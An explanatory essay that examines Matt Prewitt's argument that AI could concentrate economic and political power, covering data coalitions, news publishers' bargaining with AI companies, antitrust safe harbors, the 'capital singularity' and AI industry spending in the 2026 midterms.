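# Matt Prewitt's argument that AI could concentrate economic and political power

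## Who Matt Prewitt is and why he treats data as collectively produced

Matt Prewitt is a lawyer and writer on technology who argues that artificial intelligence could concentrate economic power, and eventually political power, in very few hands. He holds that AI systems get their abilities from information that enormous numbers of people produced together, and that whoever has the most capital can turn this information into a product and keep most of the proceeds. Wealth on that scale, he argues, buys political influence. In the extreme case, which he and his co-authors call a "capital singularity", financial, informational and market power would gather in a handful of actors, or in one. He proposes a kind of collective bargaining in which people who produce information negotiate through organisations that represent them, much as workers do through unions. His argument depends on the premise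 that information about a person is hardly ever that person's alone.

Prewitt came to the subject from antitrust, the law that restrains monopolies. He studied economics at Brown University and law at the University of Michigan and clerked at the federal court in Manhattan, according to Sutter Health's speaker biography, *Matthew Prewitt*. He then represented plaintiffs in antitrust and consumer cases before leading the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that designs and tests alternative systems of voting, property and money. RadicalxChange (2025) named Jess Scully its executive director in October 2025 and thanked Prewitt, who formerly held the post.

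He changed careers because antitrust seemed to him too narrow a tool. He told Ashley Hopkinson in *Conversation with Matt Prewitt* (2024) that it does undo concentrations of power, but often works badly and leaves many problems alone. The deeper problem, he said, is that "power begets power", since an advantage today makes a larger one possible tomorrow. He called this "the problem of problems". It is open to doubt as a general law, because many fortunes dissipate and many dominant firms lose their markets, so each claim that power compounds needs a mechanism. The mechanism he gives for information is that the more an actor knows about other people, the better it can steer them, and when a lot of information is public, the actors with the most resources learn the most from it.

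### How a model learns from pooled data

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and feed the program passages of text, and the program predicts each next word or fragment of a word. A procedure then compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of predictions, the parameters hold a great deal of information about grammar, facts and styles of reasoning. Training minimises the average error across all the text, and one person's writing is a tiny part of that average. Removing that person's writing would leave the model practically unchanged, even though the model could not exist without everyone's writing combined.

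That asymmetry matters for bargaining power, by which Prewitt means the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused. A lone contributor to a training set has almost none. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) compares this to the position of early industrial workers, whose living standards he says fell partly because machines made them interchangeable. Historians still argue over how far living standards fell, but the point about interchangeability doesn't depend on the answer.

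A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models now trail the frontier by less than a year, which limits what the frontier's owners can charge or demand. Prewitt worries that the gap may widen, because money buys computing power fairly directly. This concern does not depend on misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, because a model that does exactly what its owner wants could also concentrate power.

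### The genetic test and the trouble with individual control

Prewitt's premise that data is collectively produced is clearest in the texts about the Data Freedom Act, a proposed law that RadicalxChange sketched in 2019 and released in 2020. He helped write the first draft, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Data Cooperatives Could Give Us More Power Over Our Data*. Explaining the proposal in *Solving the Social Dilemma*, Erichsen and Prewitt (2020) write, "My data is also other peoples' data." Their first example is an email inbox, whose thousands of messages also sit in other people's inboxes, and their second is the genome.

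Suppose a woman sends saliva to a testing company and learns that she carries one copy of a rare variant that raises the risk of some cancer. If she inherited it, each of her full siblings has a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. A first cousin's chance is about one in eight, because there is a one-half chance that the variant came from the side of the family they share, a one-half chance that the cousin's parent also inherited it, and a one-half chance that this parent passed it on. A stranger's chance is far below one in a hundred. So anyone who has her result and knows the family tree has learned something about the health of a cousin who never agreed to a test.

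*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example of how relatives might be affected. An imaginary customer, Joe, gives his DNA to an ancestry service. The service sells it to a drug company, which targets Joe's family with advertisements for a diabetes treatment. The family may not mind the advertisements, but the same inference could feed a score that affects their insurance or employment, and they would have no way of knowing.

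In *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, Henderson and Prewitt (2023) trace the effects of one 23andMe test beyond the customer and her family. The customer benefits by learning about her ancestry, but relatives who wanted it kept private lose. Patients gain if researchers use the data to diagnose disease, while people with similar genes lose if insurers use it to discriminate against them. The sale looks alternately good and bad as each group is considered. The example is hypothetical and doesn't estimate the size of these effects, so it can't establish whether genetic testing does more good than harm, but it does show that the customer and the company are badly placed to judge.

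Social data is data that reveals something about people other than the person it came from, and that gains most of its value when someone pools it. These properties are separate and vary in degree across the examples. An email is in two people's possession. A genome allows calculable inferences about relatives. In a weaker case, Cochrane and colleagues imagine a firm that sees a single mother in the Bronx buy a brand of orange juice and guesses what similar women will buy. It would be odd to say that those women co-own her receipt, but they do have some interest in what happens to a million receipts like it.

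Prewitt makes two arguments against individual ownership, the first of which is logical. If Ana and Ben each had total control over their email exchange, Ana could publish it and Ben could forbid her to. They can't both have that control, which is why Henderson and Prewitt write that "if anyone has absolute control over 'their own' data, no one does". Requiring everyone's agreement doesn't help much, since using a genome would then require the consent of every cousin, and any of them could block medical research.

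Taken strictly, though, this argument rules out only *total* control. Law has many partial and overlapping rights, such as those of spouses who share a bank account. Prewitt's case depends more on the practical argument. His *Noema* essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a race to the bottom in which a few people adopt a service that collects data and their disclosures expose others, who conclude that they have little privacy left to defend and sign up too. Refusing Gmail achieves little when most of your correspondents use it. Even if each person genuinely consents, the outcome may be one that most of them would have voted against.

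For a related reason, he rejects making data free to all. He argues that open data most benefits whoever has the fastest machines. He thinks something similar happened with the printing press, which enriched press owners at writers' expense until Britain passed its first copyright act in 1710. He concludes that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed".

One can accept the argument so far without accepting Prewitt's answer to who should govern the data. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) treats consent for relatives as an open question raised by the relational nature of genetic data, and it recommends regulation, in the form of a broader law against genetic discrimination and a single body to oversee all uses. Erichsen and Prewitt had already objected to this kind of proposal. They wrote that regulators would need "superhuman knowledge", because people want different things done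 with their data and often have only half-formed views about it. That objection is fair for advertising or research but less persuasive for insurance discrimination, where a flat ban protects relatives without anyone having to find out their preferences.

### Data coalitions

Prewitt himself proposes data coalitions, organisations that bargain over data for all their members. He wrote the *Noema* essay as a look back from an imagined 2022, after a law had made such coalitions unavoidable. In that world, people choose a coalition that shares their priorities, such as privacy, research or income. Members vote directly or through delegates, and can leave for a rival coalition. The coalition has strong fiduciary duties to its members, meaning legal obligations to act in their interest, and can call a "strike". Members lose access to Slack if their coalition can't agree terms with it.

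According to the essay, volunteers could not build this alone. The law would have to require companies to deal with coalitions, or companies would buy from whoever sold cheapest. It would also have to enforce the coalitions' independence, settle disputes between them, and let people delegate the individual data rights they already hold under European and Californian law. No legislature did this on the imagined timetable, and by 2023 Henderson and Prewitt conceded that coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum".

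In their report, they ask what coalitions could do without the state. The first difficulty is that any member who can see a piece of data can copy it and pass it on. They suggest making leaks hard to believe. A coalition that wants to tell Alice that X is true sends her a cryptographic proof of the statement "either X is true, or I am Alice". Alice knows that she did not make the proof, so she learns X. If she forwards it to Bob, he cannot rule out that she made it, so he learns nothing. They acknowledge that the method works only where outsiders have no other way to check. It therefore does little for the genetic case, because Alice can always provide another saliva sample.

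The second difficulty is that neither side can judge an exchange without seeing the other's private information. In the report's example, Charlie is spending a weekend in Chicago and asks where to go on Saturday night. He likes sugary drinks and would rather nobody knew. The best answer, a place called Sweet Tooth, is in a dataset controlled by a coalition that promotes healthy eating. Charlie can't decide whether the answer is worth having until he has seen it, and the coalition can't decide whether to release it without learning what he asked. By then, that information has already been disclosed. Henderson and Prewitt therefore propose an escrow agent, a neutral third party that alone sees both sides' information, decides whether the exchange goes ahead and keeps a tamper-proof log that auditors can inspect.

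A harder problem is that the argument for coalitions also applies to them. If a woman and her cousin belong to different coalitions, her coalition's decision to license her genome exposes her cousin, just as her own decision would have. Henderson and Prewitt recognise this and say that coalitions will need a regulator or a network of escrow agents above them. That brings back some of the knowledge problem that Prewitt held against regulators in 2020, though arbitrating between a few dozen organisations is easier than guessing what millions of people want.

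Others share Prewitt's general approach. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* (2021), which he signed with the economist Daron Acemoglu and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, calls most data "interpersonal" and asks policymakers to move beyond individual ownership. Viljoen (2021) argued in the *Yale Law Journal* for replacing individual data rights with more democratic institutions, though how to design those institutions remains an open question.

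### Members who disagree

An obvious objection to collective control is that it overrides people who want to decide for themselves. A patient may want her records kept out of any AI system whatever her neighbours think, or may want to give them to a researcher whom her coalition has refused. In the *Noema* essay, Prewitt admits that his view of data "threatens to submerge the individual into a collective", but answers that it keeps individuals at the centre by giving them responsibilities. Because my disclosure affects you, my choice about it should resemble a vote more than a purchase. This explains why I should take you into account, but not why the collective's decision should bind me if I still disagree after doing so.

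By 2025 Prewitt was arguing more bluntly that an intermediary that merely passes on each person's wishes will never be a counterweight to concentrated power. To have leverage, it must bargain for everyone, so like a union it will sometimes act against a member's preference. (In this period he called much the same institution a "trusted data intermediary.") In one of his thought experiments, a country's public hospitals place all their medical data under a single intermediary, which uses it to build a leading medical AI for the citizens' benefit. The dataset is valuable largely because it is complete, so each patient who withdraws makes it slightly less valuable.

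Yet RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* lists, among its principles for these intermediaries, a right for every individual to opt out. How much control that right restores to a person depends on what she may do with her data after leaving. If she may sell it privately, the race to the bottom can start again. If she may only withhold it, the group keeps its leverage, but she cannot make her own deal. RadicalxChange's *Trusted Data Intermediaries* suggests the stricter rule, since it proposes that the EU make intermediaries the only permissible sellers of rights to train large AI models on datasets. Under either rule, her brother's intermediary can still license his genome, which is about half the same as hers.

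The 2026 policy brief, which Prewitt wrote with Cochrane and two others, is less strict. It would let people join several associations and leave them, subject to notice periods, and would make companies offer some negotiated protections to non-members too. With four authors, the brief is weak evidence that Prewitt himself has retreated from the union analogy. It also describes how Facebook let users vote on changes to its data policies from 2009, but dropped the scheme in 2012 after few took part. The brief attributes this failure to the gap in knowledge between Facebook and its users, who could only accept or reject the company's proposals. That may well be right, but a coalition also asks busy people to vote on complicated data terms. If few of them do, those few, or the staff, can override other members' preferences.

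### From platform data to AI training

Prewitt's early writing about data criticized the platforms. His June 2020 talk, *Collective Bargaining for Data*, compared the data economy with the historical exploitation of labour. Erichsen and Prewitt also wrote a response to a Netflix documentary about social media's hold on its users, mentioning AI mainly as something that might soon make the imbalance worse. The focus shifted to AI gradually. In 2023, Henderson and Prewitt cited generative models as proof that the public's contributions have value. By January 2025, AI training was the main subject, and RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act*, a later summary of the old proposal, presents it as a way to pay people for data that powers AI.

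The new target changes which part of the premise matters most. Behavioural data can expose other people, like the cousin who never took the test, but a company training a language model usually has no interest in them. A food writer's recipes reveal very little about other people, yet they help a model write recipes once the developer has pooled them with millions of others. The argument about training therefore depends on the claim about pooling, which also leaves each contributor with little bargaining power. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Prewitt, Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li consider whether contributors could get better terms by refusing together.

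## News publishing: how the value of pooled information passes to AI firms

A local newspaper may spend three months finding out that a council sold public land too cheaply. Once the story is online, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and a chatbot can tell its users what happened without sending them to the newspaper's website, but the newspaper still has to pay the reporter. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that AI will worsen an "information market failure", in which competitive markets tend to pay producers of information far less than it is worth to society because it is cheap to copy. News publishing is a good test of the claim because publishers have already sold, lost control of and sued over a good deal of information.

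### Why the price falls towards zero

In a competitive market, sellers undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of supplying one more unit. For a news story, one more copy costs almost nothing, however much the first one cost. If the land investigation cost $30,000 and nine other sites carry its findings by the afternoon, those sites don't have to recover that money, so the newspaper can't charge much more than they do.

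Anyone who wants to earn a return on information therefore has to limit competition. The June 2025 preprint of the paper describes several ways to do this. Copyright and patents create temporary monopolies, and secrecy keeps rivals from copying. The effort of extracting insight also limited competition. Copyright stops a rival from reprinting an article but not from reporting the facts in it, and for a long time publishers could tolerate this because retelling took work. For example, a reader who wanted to know what ten years of council coverage revealed about one property developer had to read all of it.

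AI removes much of that effort. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* describes how an AI system may take a sentence or two from a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning, and build an answer that leaves the user no need to visit the source. Copyright does little to protect meaning. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore expect AI to widen the gap between what information is worth and what its producers earn, unless courts interpret intellectual property rights very broadly. They also expect producers to rely more on secrecy, and a larger share of research funding to come from companies that can exploit the findings privately. Volunteers may stop contributing to public resources if they come to believe their work mainly strengthens private capital.

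The same logic applies to the AI companies, however. Vincent, Prewitt and Li point out that some labs train their models on the output of leading models, which is also information and cheap to copy. If competition pushes down the price of AI answers, readers will get much of the gain. They think value will instead move to whoever can exploit information at scale, because once everyone can analyse the same material, those with the capital to act on it have the advantage. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the economics of copying alone.

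### Arrow's paradox, and "data" versus "information"

Information is hard to sell even before anyone copies it, because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962, and Charlie, the visitor to Chicago, ran into it when he wanted to judge a tip. A newspaper offering a scoop to a chatbot company would have the same problem, since "we have a story about a council" is too vague to price, but sharing the details gives the story away. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe a version of this paradox for datasets, in which a developer has to inspect the data to judge its quality, but inspection makes a perfect copy possible. Patents partly solve the problem for inventors by letting them disclose an idea without giving it away, as *The Reverse Information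 Paradox* notes, but reporters have no such right over facts.

News publishers are in a worse position than the seller in Arrow's paradox, because AI firms have often scraped their articles before any negotiation begins. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes each contributor as facing a company that "already holds the very thing it's asking to license".

In the appendix to *Three Pathways*, Prewitt makes his own distinction between "data" and "information", which he places at two ends of a spectrum. (The joint paper uses "information" more broadly, for anything producers might sell.) Data, such as complex datasets or the works of Shakespeare, takes effort to interpret, and people have studied Shakespeare for centuries without exhausting him. Information, such as a password or a large company's earnings figures, has an obvious meaning. He considers data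 a public good, since one person's study of Shakespeare leaves just as much for everyone else. Information is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. For example, the first trader to see the earnings figures makes the profit. AI makes interpretation easier and so moves things from the data end towards the information end.

A newspaper's archive could change in this way. Twenty years of reports on planning meetings used to be data in Prewitt's sense, but an investor with a good model can ask which fields the council is likely to rezone and buy them before anyone else thinks to ask. The land is rivalrous, though the fact about it is not. Most questions about the news don't create this kind of competition, since a reader who learns why the trains are late takes nothing from the next reader. The distinction explains why open archives might favour the rich in finance or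 property, but it explains much less about ordinary news summaries, where the publisher loses because the reader never visits its site.

### An invented example with 1,000 outlets

In a hypothetical example, an AI company earns $100 million a year from a model that relies on 1,000 news outlets of similar size, which largely cover the same events. If one outlet withdraws, the others fill nearly all of the gap, and the company loses $10,000. If all 1,000 withdraw, it loses $80 million.

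The company won't pay an outlet more than it would lose by doing without that outlet. If it negotiates with the outlets one at a time, it will pay each at most $10,000, or $10 million in total. A representative who can withdraw all 1,000 at once can ask for up to $80 million, or $80,000 per outlet. If the two sides split the amount at stake equally, the outlets would get $5 million negotiating separately and $40 million negotiating together.

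The difference arises because the outlets' coverage overlaps. If each outlet covered events that no other outlet did, losing one would cost the company $80,000, and the outlets could get the same $80 million by bargaining separately. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) find a similar effect in a draft economic model of workers whose expertise trains their employer's AI. When workers in the model own their data individually, each worker's data strengthens the firm's position against the others, which may leave all the workers worse off. Collective ownership produces the best outcome.

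On the same numbers, a coalition would also be hard to hold together. If all 1,000 outlets withhold their articles, the company has no news, so the first outlet to give in is worth far more to it than the thousandth would be. If returns diminish steadily, that first outlet is worth at least $80,000, which is its share of the best possible joint deal, so every member has a reason to defect. A coalition of only 500 outlets could threaten a loss of at most $40 million, and probably much less, because the 500 outsiders would still cover most of the same events.

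All of this assumes that the outlets can refuse. If the law lets the company copy their articles anyway, or if its model has already learned what the company needs from them, much less is at stake, however the outlets bargain.

### What AI companies have paid

Some publishers do get paid. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. These sums fit the claim that the price of information depends on bargaining power better than they fit a simple reading of the theory, on which competition drives that price to almost nothing. News Corp owns many titles, so it is already something like a coalition, and it can afford to sue. The published paper calls for representatives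 for "small-to-medium sized" producers in particular, a qualification missing from the preprint's abstract.

In MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (2025), Malik Lakoubay, Henderson and Prewitt describe publishers as the weaker side in such negotiations. An AI company can get similar articles elsewhere, or take them without asking at a manageable legal risk, while a publisher that walks away may get nothing. This account fits the example, but lists of announced deals can't confirm it because they leave out publishers that asked for money and got none.

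Only 7 of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examine compensate the original creators. News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users get no share. HarperCollins splits its $5,000 per book equally with the author, and journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of the revenue, a share they won through their union. The summary page for the paper by Vincent, Prewitt and Li lists licensing deals, including Reddit's, among signs that collective bargaining is already emerging. Reddit's deal seems a weak example, since nobody negotiated for its users.

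The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude in 2024 over its use of pirated copies. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 per book (AP, 2026). Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case and that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

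The $3,000 settled claims about past copying and is not a going rate for training on a book. William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had done wrong by acquiring millions of them from pirate sites. The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training and left open any claims about what Claude writes. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book may owe the authors nothing further. The case does support the argument for acting together, since few authors would have sued a large company on their own to recover $3,000. But acting together was this effective only because the company had broken the law in a way that was easy to show.

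An internal Anthropic memo from 2021, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", also became public through the lawsuit. As RadicalxChange describes it, the unknown writer warned that large companies were using many people's labour to train AI, were keeping the profits, and would eventually make that labour obsolete. The writer proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, with contributors holding shares in proportion to what they put in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the margin that the industry might eventually reach such an arrangement, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

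No AI company has adopted the plan. RadicalxChange says this is because a company can't afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free. The memo shows that people at Anthropic, a leading lab, took the diagnosis seriously, but margin notes are poor evidence of what the company would have been willing to pay.

### Lost readers

Besides having their articles used for training, publishers can lose visits when a chatbot or an AI search summary answers a question, because the reader may never reach the article. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents an economic model of this effect. In the model, news producers earn money from visits through advertising and data collection. AI processes and transmits information more efficiently but reduces visits, which endangers the income that pays for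 the news.

Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to figures cited in the Reuters Institute essay. News executives, who have reason to be pessimistic, expect a further 43% decline. AI summaries are an obvious possible cause, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of other changes in Google's ranking or in readers' habits. They also measure traffic rather than income, and a publisher that relies on subscriptions may lose many passing visitors but little money.

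This affects what publishers should bargain over. A training licence mostly covers their archives. A retrieval licence lets a model look up current articles while it answers a question, which gives it each day's news that it can't have learned in advance. Publishers therefore probably have more leverage over retrieval, although their coverage still overlaps.

### Bargaining under an antitrust safe harbor

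To remedy this, Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose collective bargaining for information between producers' representatives and AI companies. The terms could include pay, limits on how an AI company uses the material, and duties to report on that use. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, and a thousand newspapers that jointly refuse to deal with an AI company until it pays look a lot like a cartel. A court might eventually side with them, but few small publishers would volunteer to be the test case.

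A safe harbor would remove this risk by exempting groups that meet certain conditions. In RadicalxChange's version, rights holders could form joint negotiating bodies, bargain in good faith with the big AI developers and go to binding arbitration if talks stall. The proposal's main precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets American farmers bargain through cooperatives. Vincent, writing alone in Data Leverage's *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit*, says content producers need clear antitrust rules immediately.

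The United States has not enacted such an exemption. According to RadicalxChange, the Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability. A similar bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would let news publishers bargain jointly with dominant platforms. It has repeatedly cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a floor vote. The preprint mentions that states might offer another route, because federal antitrust law sometimes exempts state policies.

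RadicalxChange argues that a safe harbor would spare Congress from deciding whether training is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but this is doubtful. A union has leverage because its members can stop working. If fair use covers training, an AI company can keep copying articles that are free to read, so publishers would have the right to organise but little to withhold. Compulsory arbitration could make up for this, but the leverage would then come from the arbitrator, who would have to decide what the articles are worth.

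Technology might help publishers withhold more. In 2025, RadicalxChange and OpenMined, which develops privacy-focused tools for sharing data, launched a pilot for news outlets. According to RadicalxChange's *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined* (2025), an outlet installs a plugin for WordPress, the common website software, and delegates control over retrieval to a representative such as a trade association. The representative can then offer many outlets' articles as one product. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy* says that OpenMined's software can also control who uses the content, how much they use and what price they pay, so that AI companies pay per use instead of buying in bulk.

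The 2025 announcement mentions "several media partners" but names no AI company that had agreed to buy. A plugin also cannot stop anyone from scraping the public version of the same page. It would work best for articles behind a paywall, or for AI companies that want reliable access to news within minutes of publication.

### Putting a price on data

Even a willing buyer would need to know how much to pay and whom. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, credits each contributor with the average improvement it makes when contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the invented example the outlets are alike, so each would get an equal share of the $80 million, or $80,000, which is eight times the most it could get by bargaining alone. Real outlets differ, and an exact calculation would mean training a model on every combination of them. For 1,000 outlets,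 the number of combinations has 302 digits. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more, avoid this retraining but are still expensive. AI companies can therefore argue that pricing the data would cost more than the data is worth.

Glen Weyl, the economist who founded RadicalxChange, and Raul Castro Fernandez reply that nobody needs an exact price for every item. According to RadicalxChange's summary of their paper, fair estimates for each kind of contributor are enough, and training already produces the information needed to make them. Scaling laws, the measured relationship between the amount of data and a model's performance, indicate the total to be shared, which can then be divided according to the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines its sources. In another invented example, if data accounted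 for $50 million of a model's value and news made up a tenth of the mixture, news producers would receive $5 million.

This is a good answer to the claim that pricing is impossible, since music collecting societies have long paid royalties based on samples and estimates. It is less helpful for deciding who deserves the money. If one newspaper breaks a story and nine sites rewrite it at the same length, a formula based on the amount of text would give nine-tenths of the payment to the rewriters. Developers also choose the mixture of training data, so they could reduce a source's share to pay it less. Scaling laws usually measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to revenue. Publishers and AI companies would have to negotiate much of this, with the estimates as a starting point.

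### The danger of a sellers' cartel

The preprint concedes, but only in a footnote, that collective action by labour could create "labor cartel" conditions that are also unhealthy for markets. A body that controlled most news could charge far more than the reporting costs, or shut out a new outlet that its members disliked. Charging everyone a high price could also protect the biggest AI companies and might concentrate the industry further, because a university or start-up can't pay the $80 million for news that OpenAI can.

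RadicalxChange replies that antitrust law exists to stop those with concentrated power from imposing bad terms on the many separate parties they deal with, and that in this market a few buyers face hundreds of millions of sellers. When buyers have that much power, letting sellers combine can bring the price closer to what it would be if many buyers competed. This argument is persuasive for freelancers and village newspapers, but less so for News Corp, which would probably dominate any coalition it joined.

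The exemption could be designed to reduce the danger. RadicalxChange's version covers bargaining with big developers, and an arbitrator could reject excessive demands. The preprint suggests that intermediaries might contribute to a data commons open to everyone except market leaders, which would spare start-ups and universities. Lawmakers could also limit the safe harbor to small and medium-sized publishers, in keeping with the published paper's emphasis, but that would weaken the coalition because AI companies could keep buying similar news from the large publishers outside it.

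## The "capital singularity": how economic advantage could become political power

Cheap copying explains why people who produce information earn little from it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li need a further argument, about capital, to explain why the gains should go to a handful of actors.

Suppose every investor in a county asks the same AI model which fields the council will rezone for housing, and they all get the same correct answer. A teacher with $3,000 in savings now knows as much as a property fund with $300 million, but only the fund can buy the fields. Analysis no longer gives anyone an advantage, and capital is the scarce input, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue.

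They then describe a feedback loop. Large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, so the owners of small pools do better by merging, and the merged pool earns more again. Owners may also find it profitable to give a few people or AI agents wide authority to make decisions, with profit as their only aim. They see no natural limit to this process, because every combination is stronger than the sum of its parts. If the loop runs to its end, it produces the capital singularity.

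An invented example shows how the loop could work. A fund of 100 grows at 12% a year and a fund of 10 at 6%. After 20 years they are worth about 965 and 32, so the gap has grown from 10-to-1 to about 30-to-1. If both had earned the same return, it would still be 10-to-1. Ten of the small funds could also merge into one fund of 100 and earn 12%. Each one's share would then reach about 96 instead of 32, so few owners would refuse to merge. The merged fund would still have ten owners, but control over the money would be concentrated, much as a pension fund's investment committee makes decisions for millions of members.

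### Do larger pools earn more?

The result depends on larger pools of capital earning higher returns. Vincent, Prewitt and Li call the historical relationship between size and returns an open empirical question. They predict that AI will give larger pools the advantage, but they support this with reasoning rather than data.

The older evidence is mixed. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty found that the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while university endowments below $100 million earned 6.2%. At those rates, a 10-to-1 gap would grow to 21-to-1 in 20 years, even without AI. Among mutual funds, however, Joseph Chen, Harrison Hong and colleagues found in 2004 that returns fell as funds grew, especially for funds that held small companies' shares, which are hard to buy in bulk without pushing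 up the price.

It isn't clear whether AI would increase or reduce the advantages of wealth and size. Piketty attributed much of the rich universities' advantage to their ability to pay for expert managers, and cheap AI might give a small college analysis of similar quality. But large organisations have always had a disadvantage, because the people at the top don't know what the people on the spot know. Friedrich Hayek made this point against central planning. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents an economic model in which powerful AI reduces this disadvantage by recording local knowledge and letting the centre process far more of it. Both this result and the prediction it would help to confirm are theoretical.

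In a simpler loop, capital also buys better AI. Writing alone in Data Leverage in June 2025, Vincent described how those who can afford to run AI systems could use them to gather more information and build stronger systems. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that if AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, the few who can afford them may capture all the value they generate. This loop depends on unequal access to AI, while the joint paper makes the bolder claim that capital would concentrate even if everyone had the same model.

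### From wealth to political power

Great wealth doesn't automatically bring political power. The joint paper and Prewitt's own writing suggest several ways wealth from AI could become political power, and the evidence for them varies widely.

First, workers could lose bargaining power. A government has reason to listen to people whose strike could stop the trains, but less reason if a machine or any other worker could replace them. Prewitt doesn't expect AI to replace people altogether, but he does expect it to make their contributions more interchangeable. *New Solidarity For An AI-Disrupted Economy* (Prewitt and Henderson, 2024) takes seriously the more extreme possibility that within five or ten years, AI might perform any well-defined cognitive task better and more cheaply than any human. People would then have to live on what they own, on endorsements, or on work such as counselling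 where the relationship itself matters.

Labour's share of American income has gradually fallen since about 1970, which is at least consistent with this. But most of the decline predates the deployment of language models. The share can also fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster, so it is a poor measure of whether workers could still win a strike.

Another possibility is large-scale manipulation. Vincent, Prewitt and Li suggest that advertising and political influence may become winner-take-all markets, in which the system best at getting people to act in its owners' interest earns the most and draws investment away from less manipulative rivals. They give no evidence that this has begun. It would require that people can't easily hear the other side, since a rival's AI could present it.

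The most direct way to turn capital into political power is to use it to influence politicians. Prewitt wrote in January 2025 that if private AI becomes extremely capable, it will probably accumulate enough capital to "thoroughly control politics". The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of this prediction.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, and its largest donors include the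 investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In the South Carolina Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

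*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs, counted together, had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

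This is evidence against the idea that wealth easily converts into political control, but it is weaker evidence about Prewitt's prediction, which concerns AI and fortunes far larger than today's. The industry could also have spent much more. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, more than eight times what all those AI donors gave.

Political money also has uses besides winning close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto groups had already spread modest sums among candidates who were certain to win, which rewarded allies and produced a record of victories that frightened lawmakers. White thinks the defeats have reduced this fear.

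Lobbying continues between elections and attracts less attention from voters. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on it in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These are small amounts for such companies, and it is hard to tell what the money bought. The rich also didn't lose everywhere, as a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

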